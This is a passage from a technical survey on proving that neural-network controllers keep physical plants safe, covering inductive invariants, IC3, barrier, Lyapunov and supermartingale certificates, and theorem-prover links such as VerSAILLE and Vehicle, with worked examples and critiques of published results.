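The network with 128 neurons per layer failed the check without noise, so a point starting in some part of the rectangle leaves it within one period. The same network was apparently safe for 50 periods according to both NNV and JuliaReach. These results are compatible because the point may never reach that part of the rectangle, or it may leave the rectangle, stay within the safe margin around it, and return. The failed check rules out this rectangle as an invariant but does not settle whether the loop is safe. Zhou and Tripakis write in their appendix that their tool verified safety in all tested scenarios, which is wrong for this network.

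A counterexample to induction is a state that meets the conditions of an induction step but leads to a violation. In the loop x′ = ReLU(4x − 5), the state 1.8 is one because it is safe but leads to the unsafe state 2.2. The loop's actual runs never reach 1.8, so this counterexample does not show that any of them is unsafe.

A failed k-induction step produces a sequence of states that ends in an unsafe state. If a run from X₀ can reach the first state of that sequence, the loop is unsafe. A counterexample to a candidate invariant I ends outside I, but not necessarily in an unsafe state, so even a reachable counterexample may only mean that I is too small. An engineer can search for a run that leads to the counterexample, raise k, or change the candidate. None of these is certain to work, because the undecidability theorem implies that, for any given proof format, some safe loops have no proof.

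### Finding candidates automatically

Finding a good candidate invariant is usually harder than checking it, and some researchers avoid the problem. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) trains controllers for safety over a fixed number of steps and gradually lengthens that horizon. The paper describes this guarantee as clearly weaker than an invariant but more practical, because it can cover a whole training episode.

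IC3, a successful hardware verification algorithm from 2011, builds the invariant out of counterexamples to induction. As *IC3-Evolve* (2026) and *CIll* (2026) explain, it keeps a series of sets, where set i contains every state the system can reach within i steps. When a state in the latest set has an unsafe successor, IC3 tries to show that the system can't reach this state within that many steps. If it succeeds, it removes the state, along with as many similar ones as it can justify. If it traces the state back to an initial one, it has found a real violation. When two neighbouring sets become equal, that set is an invariant.

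When states are real numbers, whether IC3 terminates depends on how much of the state space it removes each time. In the loop x′ = ReLU(4x − 5), the first counterexample might be 1.8. If IC3 removes only the states that become unsafe in one period, it leaves those up to 1.75, then those up to 1.6875, and so on, approaching the fixed point 5/3 but never reaching it. Removing everything above 1.5 leaves an invariant at once, since 1.5 leads to 1. IC3 therefore has to choose a bound no higher than 5/3 without being given that value.

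Researchers have begun to use language models to help find invariants. CIll shows a model the counterexamples to induction and asks it for invariants, and *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) combines a model with IC3 for protocols that coordinate several computers. A wrong suggestion can waste time, but it can't produce a false proof, because a solver still checks the conditions. These methods target circuits and protocols, so their results don't show how well the approach works on a neural network that controls a physical plant. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), which is closer to control, a language model proposes the proof, and an SMT solver or the proof assistant Lean checks it. In one of its problems, the plant has six state variables, and the model has to find a set in which suitable commands can always keep the state.

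*Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to find invariants for neural network controllers. It assumes that a manufacturer hands a finished controller to a certification authority, which can't retrain it. The method fixes a box and changes the coordinates until the loop stays inside it, rather than searching for a complicated shape that fits the loop.

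An example from the previous section shows why this can work. For an object with position p and velocity v, no box in p and v can be an invariant, whatever the controller does. But with the controller u = −2p − 3v and the new coordinate q = p + v, the equations become

dp/dt = q − p and dq/dt = −2q.

The box where p and q both lie between −1 and 1 is an invariant. The earlier checks of the sides p = 1 and p + v = 1, and of their mirror images, prove this.

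Song and colleagues learn a nonlinear change of coordinates using a neural network with an exact inverse. In training, they follow the loop for three to five periods from sampled states in the box and penalise runs that leave a slightly smaller box. They concentrate on the box's boundary and on states where earlier attempts failed. Sampling cannot prove condition 2 for every state, so the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN then checks it for the whole box, treating the controller, the plant and the change of coordinates as one function. Zhou and Tripakis had found that the verifiers available to them could not handle the plant, but that obstacle seems to be disappearing for plants with a single response.

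Song and colleagues' method found an invariant for all 45 test systems, and the method they compared it with found none. That comparison is weak evidence because they had to adapt the other method from a related problem in which the controller may change during the search. Their program reports success as soon as condition 2 holds, so someone still has to check that the set contains the system's starting states and stays clear of the unsafe ones, with a margin for motion between samples. A tiny set around a resting point could satisfy condition 2 and be of little use to the authority.

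Sometimes no candidate can succeed because no controller could keep the plant safe from the given initial states. The method of Ye and colleagues can sometimes detect this. It computes a set in which safe commands exist and a larger set that contains every state from which the plant can stay safe forever. If an initial state lies outside the larger set, no suitable invariant exists, and the initial set or the plant has to change.

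## Barrier and Lyapunov functions, with and without random disturbance

Song and colleagues found invariants by reshaping a box. A more common approach is to describe the invariant with a certificate function, which assigns a number to every state, because training can adjust a function's values gradually. A few inequalities about how this number changes over one control period then prove that a property holds for all time.

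### Barrier functions

A barrier function h separates the initial states from the unsafe ones. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) places three conditions on h. In these conditions, F(x) is again the state one period after x, and λ is a constant with 0 < λ ≤ 1.

1. h(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
2. h(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
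3. h(F(x)) ≤ (1 − λ) h(x) for every state.

If h(x) ≤ 0, the third condition makes h(F(x)) ≤ 0, so the states with h ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant. For the loop x′ = 0.9x, which starts in [−1, 1] and becomes unsafe when |x| ≥ 2, h(x) = x² − 1 works with λ = 0.19. At the next state, h(x′) = 0.81x² − 1, which is below the third condition's limit of 0.81x² − 0.81.

The third condition is stricter than safety requires, because it also applies to states where h is positive. Suppose a car that has crashed stays where it is, so F(x) = x for the crashed state. The condition then becomes h(x) ≤ (1 − λ) h(x), which is false for any positive h(x). No barrier function of this kind exists for that car, however safely it drives. Requiring the third condition only where h(x) ≤ 0 fixes this, and the safety argument still holds.

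*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* restricts its barrier condition in this way, but for continuous time. Wherever h is at most 0, it may rise no faster than α|h|, for some constant α > 0. This limit shrinks to zero as h approaches 0, so no run crosses into the positive range. The condition covers every instant, but only if the controller acts continuously. A related condition requires only that some allowed command keep h within the limit. Like the sets of Ye and colleagues, it does not prove that a given network is safe.

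### Lyapunov functions and arrival

A Lyapunov function V is for proving convergence. It measures, roughly, how far the plant is from its equilibrium x*, a state in which the loop stays at rest. The discrete-time conditions are

V(x*) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for every other state,

V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x), for some constant κ between 0 and 1.

V then shrinks by at least the fraction κ every period, so the state approaches x*. For the system x′ = 0.9x, the function V(x) = x² satisfies the conditions with κ = 0.19.

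The state eventually enters any target set that contains all states close to x*, though it may never equal x* exactly, so a Lyapunov function can prove the arrival part of a reach-avoid claim. A simpler version of the third condition, V(F(x)) < V(x), proves arrival without giving a deadline. If κ is known, a deadline can be calculated, because V after k periods is at most (1 − κ)^k times its initial value. For κ = 0.1, V falls to a hundredth of its initial value within 44 periods.

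A run that converges to the equilibrium can still pass through an unsafe state on the way. A Lyapunov function V rules this out if V is larger at every unsafe state than at every initial state.

### The region of attraction

Most controllers can bring the plant back only from some states. Take the plant x′ = 1.1x + u again, with the two-neuron network

u = −0.2 (ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1).

Between −1 and 1 the command equals −0.2x, and its magnitude never exceeds 0.2. From 1.9 the state falls to 1.89, but from 2.1 it rises to 2.11 and keeps growing. The region of attraction, which is the set of starting states whose runs converge to 0, is the open interval from −2 to 2.

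A Lyapunov proof usually covers only part of this region. With V(x) = x² and κ = 0.01, the third condition holds for |x| up to about 1.90. With κ = 0.1 it holds only up to 1.32, so a proof of faster convergence covers fewer states.

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN can check a condition only over a box. Requiring V to fall everywhere in the box often fails even when a valid proof exists. In the example, a check over [−3, 3] would fail at x = 2.5, where the state rises to 2.55. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* therefore uses a level ρ and asks the verifier to show, for every x in the box, that one of two things is true:

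- V(x) ≥ ρ, so the proof does not need to cover x.
- V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x), and F(x) is in the box.

The certified region is the set of states in the box with V below ρ. From any of these states, the next state is in the box and has a smaller V, so it is in the region too. Without the requirement to stay in the box, a run could move to a state where nobody has checked V. For the same reason, the proof does not cover runs that start outside the region, although some may converge.

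The method also works with a bounded disturbance w. The condition becomes V(F(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w), where ψ(w) ≤ ν. If ν ≤ κρ, V stays at or below ρ, because (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. For x′ = 0.9x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, taking V(x) = |x|, κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1 again shows that the state never leaves [−1, 1].

### Training a certificate and checking it

Engineers rarely know a formula for V or h in advance, so they train a neural network to provide one, often together with the controller. The usual procedure is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

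1. A training program picks sample states and adjusts the networks until the conditions hold at those states.
2. A verifier checks the conditions over the whole region.
3. If the verifier finds violations, the training program adds those states to its samples and starts again.

The cycle ends when the verifier finds a proof or time runs out.

As with any inductive invariant, the check covers a single period. alpha-beta-CROWN first uses gradient descent to search for a violation. If it finds none, it bounds the combined function of plant, controller and certificate, and splits any box where the bound is inconclusive. A GPU can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of state variables, as it does for enclosures.

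*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that without a good starting point, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. Earlier methods therefore started from a controller that already worked. Li and colleagues add a first stage that produces a good starting point for continuous-time plants.

That stage uses a theorem by Zubov. A run's distance from the equilibrium, added up over all time, is typically finite if the run converges and infinite otherwise. Applying tanh to this total gives a number between 0 and 1, which is 1 exactly for states outside the region of attraction. A network trained to approximate this number therefore estimates where the region ends. The program draws half its samples from inside the estimated region and half from outside. Sampling the training box at random would work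 badly, since for a pole on a cart the final region filled less than 1 percent of the box. The box starts small and grows to include the farthest states that converging runs pass through.

The certified regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods, though in a system with six variables, 150,000 times the volume means only about seven times the width in each direction. Checking was 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, a solver that works with the margin of error δ described earlier. The speed-ups cover only the systems for which a formal check succeeded.

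Another approach is to train the networks to be easy to verify. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, divide the region into boxes and train the networks to reduce the verifier's bound on the violation in each box. Ordinary training removes violations at individual points, but the verifier's bounds can still be too loose to prove that none remain. After each round, the program splits the boxes it could not verify, and the final check reuses the smaller boxes. The training also has to reward a large certified region, because otherwise the networks could satisfy the conditions by making V large almost everywhere, leaving hardly any states in that region.

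Their largest test system was a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, which normally has six state variables. When the controller receives the true state, the check took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for the best earlier method, a speed-up of 80 times, and the certified region had 16 times the volume. When the controller has to estimate the state from sensor readings, the check must also cover the estimation errors. It took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, a speed-up of 11 times, and the certified region was 164 times larger. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, which shares two authors with this work, mentions a speed-up of only 5 times for the same kind of quadrotor, without giving the settings.

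### The exception near the equilibrium

V is already zero at the equilibrium, so it does not fall there. Nearby, it falls by very little, and a verifier's bounds may be too coarse to confirm the decrease. For example, if x′ = F(x) = 0.9x and V(x) = x², then on a box from 0 to a small number d, V(F(x)) can be as large as 0.81d² and V(x) as small as 0. A verifier that bounds the two separately cannot show that V falls, however small d is, so splitting the box further does not help. In the method of Li and colleagues, V is not exactly zero at the equilibrium, so real violations also occur nearby.

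The proof leaves out a small set around the equilibrium. It requires that the Lyapunov function V falls wherever its value lies between two chosen levels c₁ < c₂, and that no run leaves the box while V is below c₂. Every run that starts with V at most c₂ then reaches the set where V is at most c₁ in finite time and stays there. This is enough if every state in the small set is an acceptable destination, but it does not prove convergence to the equilibrium itself.

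The argument relies on continuous time, where a run can leave the small set only by passing through states where V falls. In discrete time, the state could jump from the small set to outside the larger one in a single period. A discrete-time check therefore has to cover the small set too, for instance by showing that every state in it leads to the certified region after one period.

Another solution is to allow a small tolerance. An example in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* has κ = 0.1 and lets V(F(x)) exceed (1 − κ) V(x) by up to 10⁻⁶. If the run stays in the checked box, V eventually drops to about 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵ or below. With V(x) = x², |x| ends up below about 0.003.

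### Certificates that hold for any delay

Delays can make a stable loop unstable, and their length is often unknown. Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, give conditions under which a loop converges for every constant delay. The plant has to be linear and positive, where positive means that state variables that start non-negative stay non-negative. This is true of drug concentrations in the blood, but it rules out a pendulum, whose angle can change sign.

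In their example, the network reads the sum y of three state variables. The first variable changes at the rate

−8x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + 3y(t − τ) + u(t − τ),

where τ is the delay and u is the network's command. The other two have similar equations. Without control the plant is unstable. For y between 0 and 4.5, the network's output always lies between −3y and −2.44y, so the two delayed terms together lie between 0 and 0.56y(t − τ).

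A hand calculation shows why the delay doesn't matter. Suppose all three variables have stayed between 0 and c for the last τ seconds, and x₁ reaches c. The terms without delay in its rate of change then add up to at most −8c + 3c = −5c, and the delayed terms add at most 0.56 × 3c = 1.68c, so x₁ falls. The same holds for the other two variables, so none can exceed c, whatever the value of τ. None can become negative either, because the rate of change of a variable at 0 is never negative. If c is at most 1.5, y also stays within the range for which the bounds on the network hold.

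To prove convergence, Montazeri and Siami use a weighted sum of the variables as a Lyapunov function and add an integral over the last τ seconds to account for the delayed terms. Checking the conditions took about 0.00005 seconds. The method they compared it with, which solves a large optimisation problem that depends on the delay, took 2.22 seconds in one setting and found no certificate in the other.

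The theorem covers constant delays, so it does not directly apply to a digital controller, which holds each command while the data behind it age from 0 to T seconds. The stability theorem for plants with both delay and uncertain coefficients is stated as a global result, but the bounds on the network hold only for a limited range of y. In general, applying it requires showing that the loop stays in that range, as the calculation above does for this example. Montazeri and Siami leave the analysis of the region of attraction to earlier work.

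### Safe for ever, with what probability?

The proofs so far hold for every disturbance within a given bound. Wind gusts and sensor noise are often easier to describe with probabilities, and this changes what one can prove about the system over unlimited time.

If the loop has at least a 0.001 chance of failing in every period, whatever happened before, the probability that it runs for 1,000 periods without failing is at most 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. This probability tends to zero as the number of periods grows. With a much better controller, the chance of failure might be one in a billion per period. A loop that runs ten times per second would then fail within an hour with a probability of about 0.00004. Most engineers would accept that risk, but the probability that the loop stays safe forever is still zero.

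This situation is common because noise is often modelled with a normal distribution, which has no upper limit. In the loop x′ = 0.9x + w with normally distributed w, a single large value of w can push the state past 2 from anywhere. The claim "safe for ever with high probability" is therefore false for this loop, even if w is usually very small.

### Supermartingale certificates

An infinite-horizon bound does exist for some loops, and a certificate function can prove it. Let r be a function of the state that satisfies these conditions:

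- r(x) ≥ 0 for every state.
- r(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state.
- From every safe state x, the expected value of r one period later is at most r(x).

The probability that a run from x₀ ever becomes unsafe is then at most r(x₀). If each run stops when it first becomes unsafe, the expected value of r never rises above r(x₀). If a fraction p of the runs has become unsafe, those runs alone contribute at least p to the expected value, so p cannot be larger than r(x₀). The values of r along these stopped runs form a supermartingale, a sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its current value.

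For example, a loop might multiply x by either 0.5 or 1.4 in each period, with equal probability, and be unsafe when |x| is at least 2. With r(x) = |x|/2, the expected value of r after one period is 0.95r(x), so the conditions hold. From any start within 0.1 of zero, the loop stays safe forever with probability at least 0.95. It can still become unsafe, since nine increases in a row (a chance of 1 in 512) take the state from 0.1 past 2.

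This bound is possible because the disturbance shrinks with the state, so the risk per period tends to fall as the run continues. In the loop with normal noise, the risk per period never drops below a fixed positive number. An infinite-horizon bound is also possible when the task ends, or when the noise is limited and the loop can settle into a set it cannot leave.

### Bounds that weaken with the horizon

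For other loops one can allow the expected value of r to rise by up to a constant c per period. If r is at least ℓ on every unsafe state, the probability of staying safe for N periods is at least

1 − (r(x₀) + cN)/ℓ.

Zhi and colleagues take this condition from Steinhardt and Tedrake (2012). The bound on the risk grows linearly with N, so after enough periods it exceeds 1 and becomes useless.

Suppose x′ = 0.9x + w, where w has a standard deviation of 0.05, and r(x) = x². The expected next value of r is 0.81x² + 0.0025, so c = 0.0025, and ℓ is 4. From x₀ = 0, the risk over N periods is at most N/1,600. This bound becomes useless after 1,600 periods, which is under three minutes at ten periods per second. With r(x) = x⁴, the risk is at most about N/127,000, so the bound remains useful for almost 80 times as long. The true risk is far smaller than either bound, because the long-run standard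 deviation of x is about 0.11, which puts 2 more than 17 standard deviations from zero. A weak bound may therefore reflect a poor choice of r rather than a dangerous controller.

### One framework for certain and probable safety

Zhi and colleagues combine these methods in a tool called UniQQ. It first looks for a barrier function that works for every possible value of the noise. If training fails, it looks for bounds on the probability of staying safe forever. If the lower bound is too low to be useful, UniQQ computes bounds for a fixed number of periods.

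They tested it on a pole on a cart, a pendulum, the TORA cart and a benchmark called B1, adding uniformly distributed noise to the state the network read. Without noise, they found a barrier function for each of the four systems. With a little noise on the pole and the TORA cart, they found no ordinary barrier function but did find a 2-inductive one. This kind uses k-induction and requires that whenever two consecutive states have h ≤ 0, the next one does too. At the highest noise levels, simulated runs of every system became unsafe, so no proof of certain safety could exist.

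The probability bounds also have 2-inductive versions. The expected value of r may then rise by up to c in one period, as long as it doesn't rise over two periods. The probability of staying safe forever is at least 1 − 2r(x₀) − c, instead of 1 − r(x₀). The bound includes r(x₀) twice, once for the even periods and once for the odd ones. If r(x₀) = 0.05 and c = 0.01, the guarantee drops from 0.95 to 0.89. In return, training is easier. The table shows the average time to find each certificate, in seconds.

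| System | Lower bound | Lower bound, 2-inductive | Upper bound | Upper bound, 2-inductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 2,318.5 | 1,876.0 | 2,891.9 | 2,275.3 |
| Pendulum | 1,941.6 | 1,524.0 | 2,282.7 | 1,491.5 |
| TORA cart | 280.3 | 218.5 | 895.1 | 650.7 |
| B1 | 587.4 | 313.6 | 1,127.3 | 840.1 |

The 2-inductive certificates took about 25 percent less time overall but gave looser bounds. Comparing r with simulated failure rates during training had the opposite effect and improved the lower bounds by 47.5 percent on average. All simulation results fell between the lower and upper bounds. But the published bounds are averages over 10,000 initial states, so they don't guarantee the same probability for the worst of those states.

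Besides their linear lower bound on the survival probability, Zhi and colleagues give an exponential one, which is wrong as printed. A counterexample is a loop with a safe state 0 and an unsafe state 1, which moves from 0 to 1 with a probability of 0.001 per period and then stays there. The function r(x) = x meets the printed conditions with α = 2 and β = 0.001. The formula then gives a survival probability of at least 0.998 over any number of periods, but the true probability over 1,000 periods is 0.37. The formula is valid when α is below 1 and β is not negative, but the risk it allows then grows exponentially with the horizon. In the experiments, the exponential lower bounds exceeded the linear ones at later times, which suggests that α was above 1. If so, those exponential bounds may not be valid.

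The printed check for the infinite-horizon lower bound has a different problem, in that no function can pass it. The check requires the expected value of r to fall by a fixed margin at every safe point on a grid of states. This margin is larger than the amount r can vary between neighbouring grid points, so at the safe grid point where r is lowest, the next state would need a value of r lower than any that exists. The check needs an exception like the one for Lyapunov functions near the equilibrium, and the program presumably made one. The conditions for the infinite-horizon upper bound also contradict each other. They require r to be lower on unsafe states than on initial ones, yet to rise on average from every safe state, which is impossible at the safe state where r is highest. These errors do not affect the infinite-horizon lower bound itself or the linear lower bound.

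Similar mistakes have occurred elsewhere. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by So, Clark and Fan whose title states that the almost-sure safety guarantees of one type of stochastic barrier function "do not hold".

Later work has extended supermartingale certificates to more kinds of requirement. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) and *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) concern ω-regular requirements, such as returning to a target again and again. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) deals with reach-avoid tasks for plants under continuous random disturbance. It trains the controller and certificate together, with the certificate's conditions built in as hard constraints, instead of only penalising violations at sampled states. Its certificate network cannot use ReLUs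 because the conditions involve second derivatives, which a ReLU doesn't have at zero.

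## Proofs that join a theorem prover to a network verifier

Training a certificate leaves it to a program to discover why the loop is safe. For many plants engineers already know why, because they can work out by hand which commands are safe in which states. They can then split the safety proof into two parts:

1. Any controller that meets a certain condition keeps the plant safe for all time.
2. This particular network meets the condition.

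The first part doesn't involve a network, so a person can prove it with algebra and calculus in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. The second part concerns a single execution of the network, so a network verifier can check it. Someone who retrains the network has to repeat only the second part.

### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues apply this approach in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* to a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990. A car drives along a straight road while a crosswind pushes it sideways. In Vehicle's tutorial on the same problem, *Exporting to Agda*, the road is 6 units wide, so the car has to stay within 3 units of the centre line. The original hand-written controller keeps the car within those limits, according to the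 documentation of the theorem prover Imandra. Daggitt and colleagues replace that controller with a neural network.

Let p be the car's position across the road, v its sideways velocity from steering, w the wind speed and s the latest sensor reading. In each period, these values change in the following order:

w′ = w + d, where the wind shift d is at most 1 in size

p′ = p + v + w′

s′ = p′ + e′, where the sensor error e′ is at most 0.25 in size

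v′ = v + u, where u is the network's output for the readings s′ and s

The condition on the network is that, for all readings up to 3.25 in size,

|u + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

In other words, the network must return s − 2s′ with an error below 1.25. With exact sensors and no network error, this command would cancel the car's drift, so the car's next position would be off the centre line only by the next wind shift.

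The proof is an induction, and its invariant is that p is below 3 in size, p + v + w is below 2 in size, and the last sensor error e = s − p is at most 0.25 in size. A car that starts on the centre line with no wind and no sideways velocity satisfies all three. One period preserves them:

- The new position p′ equals (p + v + w) + d, so its size is below 2 + 1 = 3. The car is still on the road, and the new reading is below 3.25 in size, so the condition on the network applies.
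- Since v + w′ = p′ − p, the new sum p′ + v′ + w′ equals 2p′ − p + u. Written in terms of the readings, this is (u + 2s′ − s) − 2e′ + e, which is below 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2 in size.

The limit of 1.25 has no slack. In the run below, the wind rises by 1 every period, the sensor reads 0.25 too high and then 0.25 too low, and the network's error is 1.25 each time.

| Period | Wind | Position | Sensor reading | Command | New velocity |
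|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | | | |

The car reaches the edge of the road in the third period. If the network's error could be 1.3, the car would be at 3.05.

The wind can keep rising in this model, so after n periods it can have any speed up to n. The reachable set therefore grows without limit, and an enclosure that bounds the wind and the velocity separately never reaches a fixed point. The induction avoids this by bounding only p + v + w, the sum of position, velocity and wind speed. A template with the right directions could probably do the same, but someone would first have to identify p + v + w as a direction to include.

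A safe network can also fail the condition. Suppose a network returns s − 2s′ when both readings are at most 2 in absolute value, and returns 0 otherwise. With no network error, p + v + w stays within 0.75, the car stays within 1.75 of the centre line, and no reading exceeds 2 in absolute value. But the verifier rejects the network because u + 2s′ − s is 6 for the readings s′ = 3 and s = 0, which never occur.

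### Control envelopes

The crosswind model moves the car once per period and ignores the time in between. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use a logic designed for continuous motion. In differential dynamic logic, one writes the controller and the plant as a small program that can contain differential equations. The safety claim has the form

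initial condition → [(controller; plant)*] safe,

where the star means "repeat any number of times" and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The plant may run for any time up to T before the controller acts again, so the claim covers the instants between samples and also controllers with irregular timing. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs in this logic.

The controller in such a proof is usually a control envelope, which allows several commands in each state instead of choosing one. In the cruise control example, p is the gap to the car in front and v is the rate at which the gap changes, so v is negative when the cars are getting closer. The command a is added to v at a steady rate, and a positive a means braking. The strongest braking is B. The invariant is

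p > 0 and v² ≤ 2Bp,

which means that full braking can still prevent a collision. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows weaker braking or acceleration only if the invariant will still hold after T seconds, with an extra condition to rule out a collision in the meantime.

The experiments use B = 100 and T = 0.1. At a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, full braking needs a distance of 25²/200 = 3.125, so the state satisfies the invariant. If the car coasts for one period, the gap shrinks to 2.5, which is less than the 3.125 it still needs to brake. The envelope therefore requires a to be above 21.6.

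Teuber and colleagues' method, VerSAILLE, connects a network to an envelope in three steps:

1. A person proves in KeYmaera X that every controller within the envelope is safe.
2. An existing method, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula that is true for exactly those pairs of state and command that the envelope allows.
3. A network verifier checks that the network's command satisfies this formula in every state where the invariant holds.

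If the check succeeds, the envelope allows everything the network does, so the safety proof for the envelope also applies to the network. The formula plays the same role as the bridge of Zhou and Tripakis, except that a human proof replaces the solver on the plant's side.

Someone has to find the envelope, and a bad choice can rule out good controllers. Envelopes already exist for some systems. For aircraft collision avoidance, Teuber and colleagues used one that Jeannin and others had proved safe years earlier. They also point to a tool that constructs envelopes automatically. They think the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time.

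### Conditions with squares in them

The condition for the crosswind car is linear, but the cruise control formula contains v². Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, written as one list of requirements on the inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The formulas from VerSAILLE combine many conditions with "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, and implemented it for ReLU networks in the tool N3V.

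Mosaic first encloses each curved boundary between straight lines. It then divides the inputs into regions that don't overlap. An ordinary verifier receives each region together with all the outputs forbidden there, so it never has to analyse the same region twice. In the collision avoidance study, Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries, whereas writing out every combination of conditions would have produced up to 39 trillion cases for one network.

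The straight-line approximations can cause false alarms, so Mosaic checks each counterexample against the original curved condition. Near any counterexample, a ReLU network computes a single linear formula. Mosaic substitutes this formula for the network and uses a general solver to check whether the condition fails there. The solver then has only as many unknowns as the network has inputs, which is two for cruise control. This makes Mosaic sound and complete for checking the condition on the network. The network would take any unsafe action Mosaic finds in some state, but the loop may never reach that state.

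### Results for cruise control

The larger of the two original cruise control networks had four layers of 64 neurons. N3V found that about 3 percent of the network's inputs led to unsafe actions, some of which caused crashes in simulation. One crash followed a wrong decision near a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25. Teuber and colleagues retrained the network, starting about 13 percent of the runs in the unsafe regions N3V had found. After two rounds, N3V proved the network safe except at gaps below 0.08 with a relative speed close to zero, where an emergency brake can take over.

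They also tried four tools that compute enclosures, with several settings for each:

| Tool | Settings tried | Time | Share of states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 4 | 711 s | 0.009% | safe for 0.1 s |
| JuliaReach | 4 | – | 0.009% | unknown |
| CORA | 10 | – | 0.009% | unknown |
| POLAR | 12 | – | 0.009% | unknown |
| N3V | 1 | 124 s | 100% | safe for unlimited time |

The comparison somewhat favours N3V. The other tools analysed the original network, which is unsafe in places, while N3V's time of 124 seconds corresponds to the retrained network. The 100 percent figure also excludes the small region left to the emergency brake. The time doesn't include finding and proving the envelope, which removed the plant from the problem before N3V started.

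The example is also unusually hard for enclosure tools. If its units are metres and seconds, the car can brake at ten times the acceleration of gravity. NNV managed 0.1 seconds here, which is one control period, whereas CORA verified the competition's cruise control benchmark for 50 periods.

Teuber and colleagues also used NNV to check directly whether the system can leave the invariant in one period. NNV can't represent the invariant's curved boundary, so they approximated it with straight lines and left out states close to the edge. With some settings, NNV then "verified" the original network for gaps between 2 and 3, although that network has real counterexamples. A wrong command does the most harm in states near the edge, so leaving them out defeats the purpose of the check.

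In another experiment, they trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew 30,000 steps without a crash, but N3V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The training had used random gusts, and the dangerous sequences of gusts were so rare that they had not come up.

### Results for collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues checked eight of the nine VerticalCAS networks, leaving out the one used after "clear of conflict". Each network has 270 neurons. The intruder flies level, the height difference is at most 8,000 feet, and the aircraft are between 6 and 40 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

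The two networks used after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, each in about 20 minutes. The other six failed. Listing all the unsafe regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network and produced between 5,259 and 49,428 regions for each. In one counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the network reverses this to a descent at the same rate, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

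These failures do not necessarily contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that VerticalCAS is safe for all time, because that proof covers only the states that can arise once an intruder appears at the edge of the sensor range. VerSAILLE checks every state in the envelope's invariant with every previous advisory, whether or not an encounter can lead there. An aircraft that starts in one of the 49,428 regions may be in danger, but the analysis does not show that an aircraft following the networks' advice can reach one.

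The two positive results have limited scope. The system changes networks whenever the advisory changes, so an encounter that starts with one of the two proved networks may continue with one of the other six. The check also ignores every case in which the network outputs "clear of conflict". Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for both proved networks when the intruder climbs or descends.

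### Making sure the two proofs fit together

In VerSAILLE, KeYmaera X checks the envelope, N3V checks the network, and a theorem proved on paper connects the two results. Daggitt and colleagues, who include Teuber, criticise this arrangement because no program checks that both tools worked on the same condition. Small slips are easy to make here. In the cruise control paper, the rate of change of the relative speed is a in one place and −a in another. This may be only a misprint, but the paper alone doesn't rule out that the two tools used different signs.

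Their remedy is Vehicle, a language for writing conditions on networks. A person writes a condition once, and Vehicle translates it into a training objective, queries for the network verifier Marabou, and a file for a theorem prover. It supports four provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra), and Daggitt and colleagues proved the crosswind car safe in each. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can also check that the network file hasn't changed since Marabou verified it.

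The proof still depends on Marabou's answer being correct. The theorem prover records the condition as an axiom or assumption, so a bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could lead the prover to accept a false theorem. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge the risk of mistranslation but consider it low because the language is deliberately small.

The files printed in their appendix give a reason for more caution, because they don't all scale the sensor readings the same way. The Agda and Imandra files convert a reading r to (r + 4)/8 before passing it to the crosswind network. The Rocq file, as printed, lacks the brackets around r + 4, so Rocq would parse the formula as r + 4/8. For a reading of 3, the network receives 0.875 with the brackets and 3.5 without them, and at most one version can match what Marabou checked. Rocq would accept the safety proof either way, since it can't compare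 the axiom with the real network.

Verifiers that produce proofs could remove most of the need for this trust. A proof checker for Marabou's results already exists in Imandra, and Daggitt and colleagues expect that Vehicle can use such checkers. Putting the whole network into the theorem prover isn't yet realistic, because earlier attempts had trouble with network size. Vehicle's link to Marabou supports only linear conditions, so it can't yet handle the cruise control envelope.

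### Dosing an antibiotic

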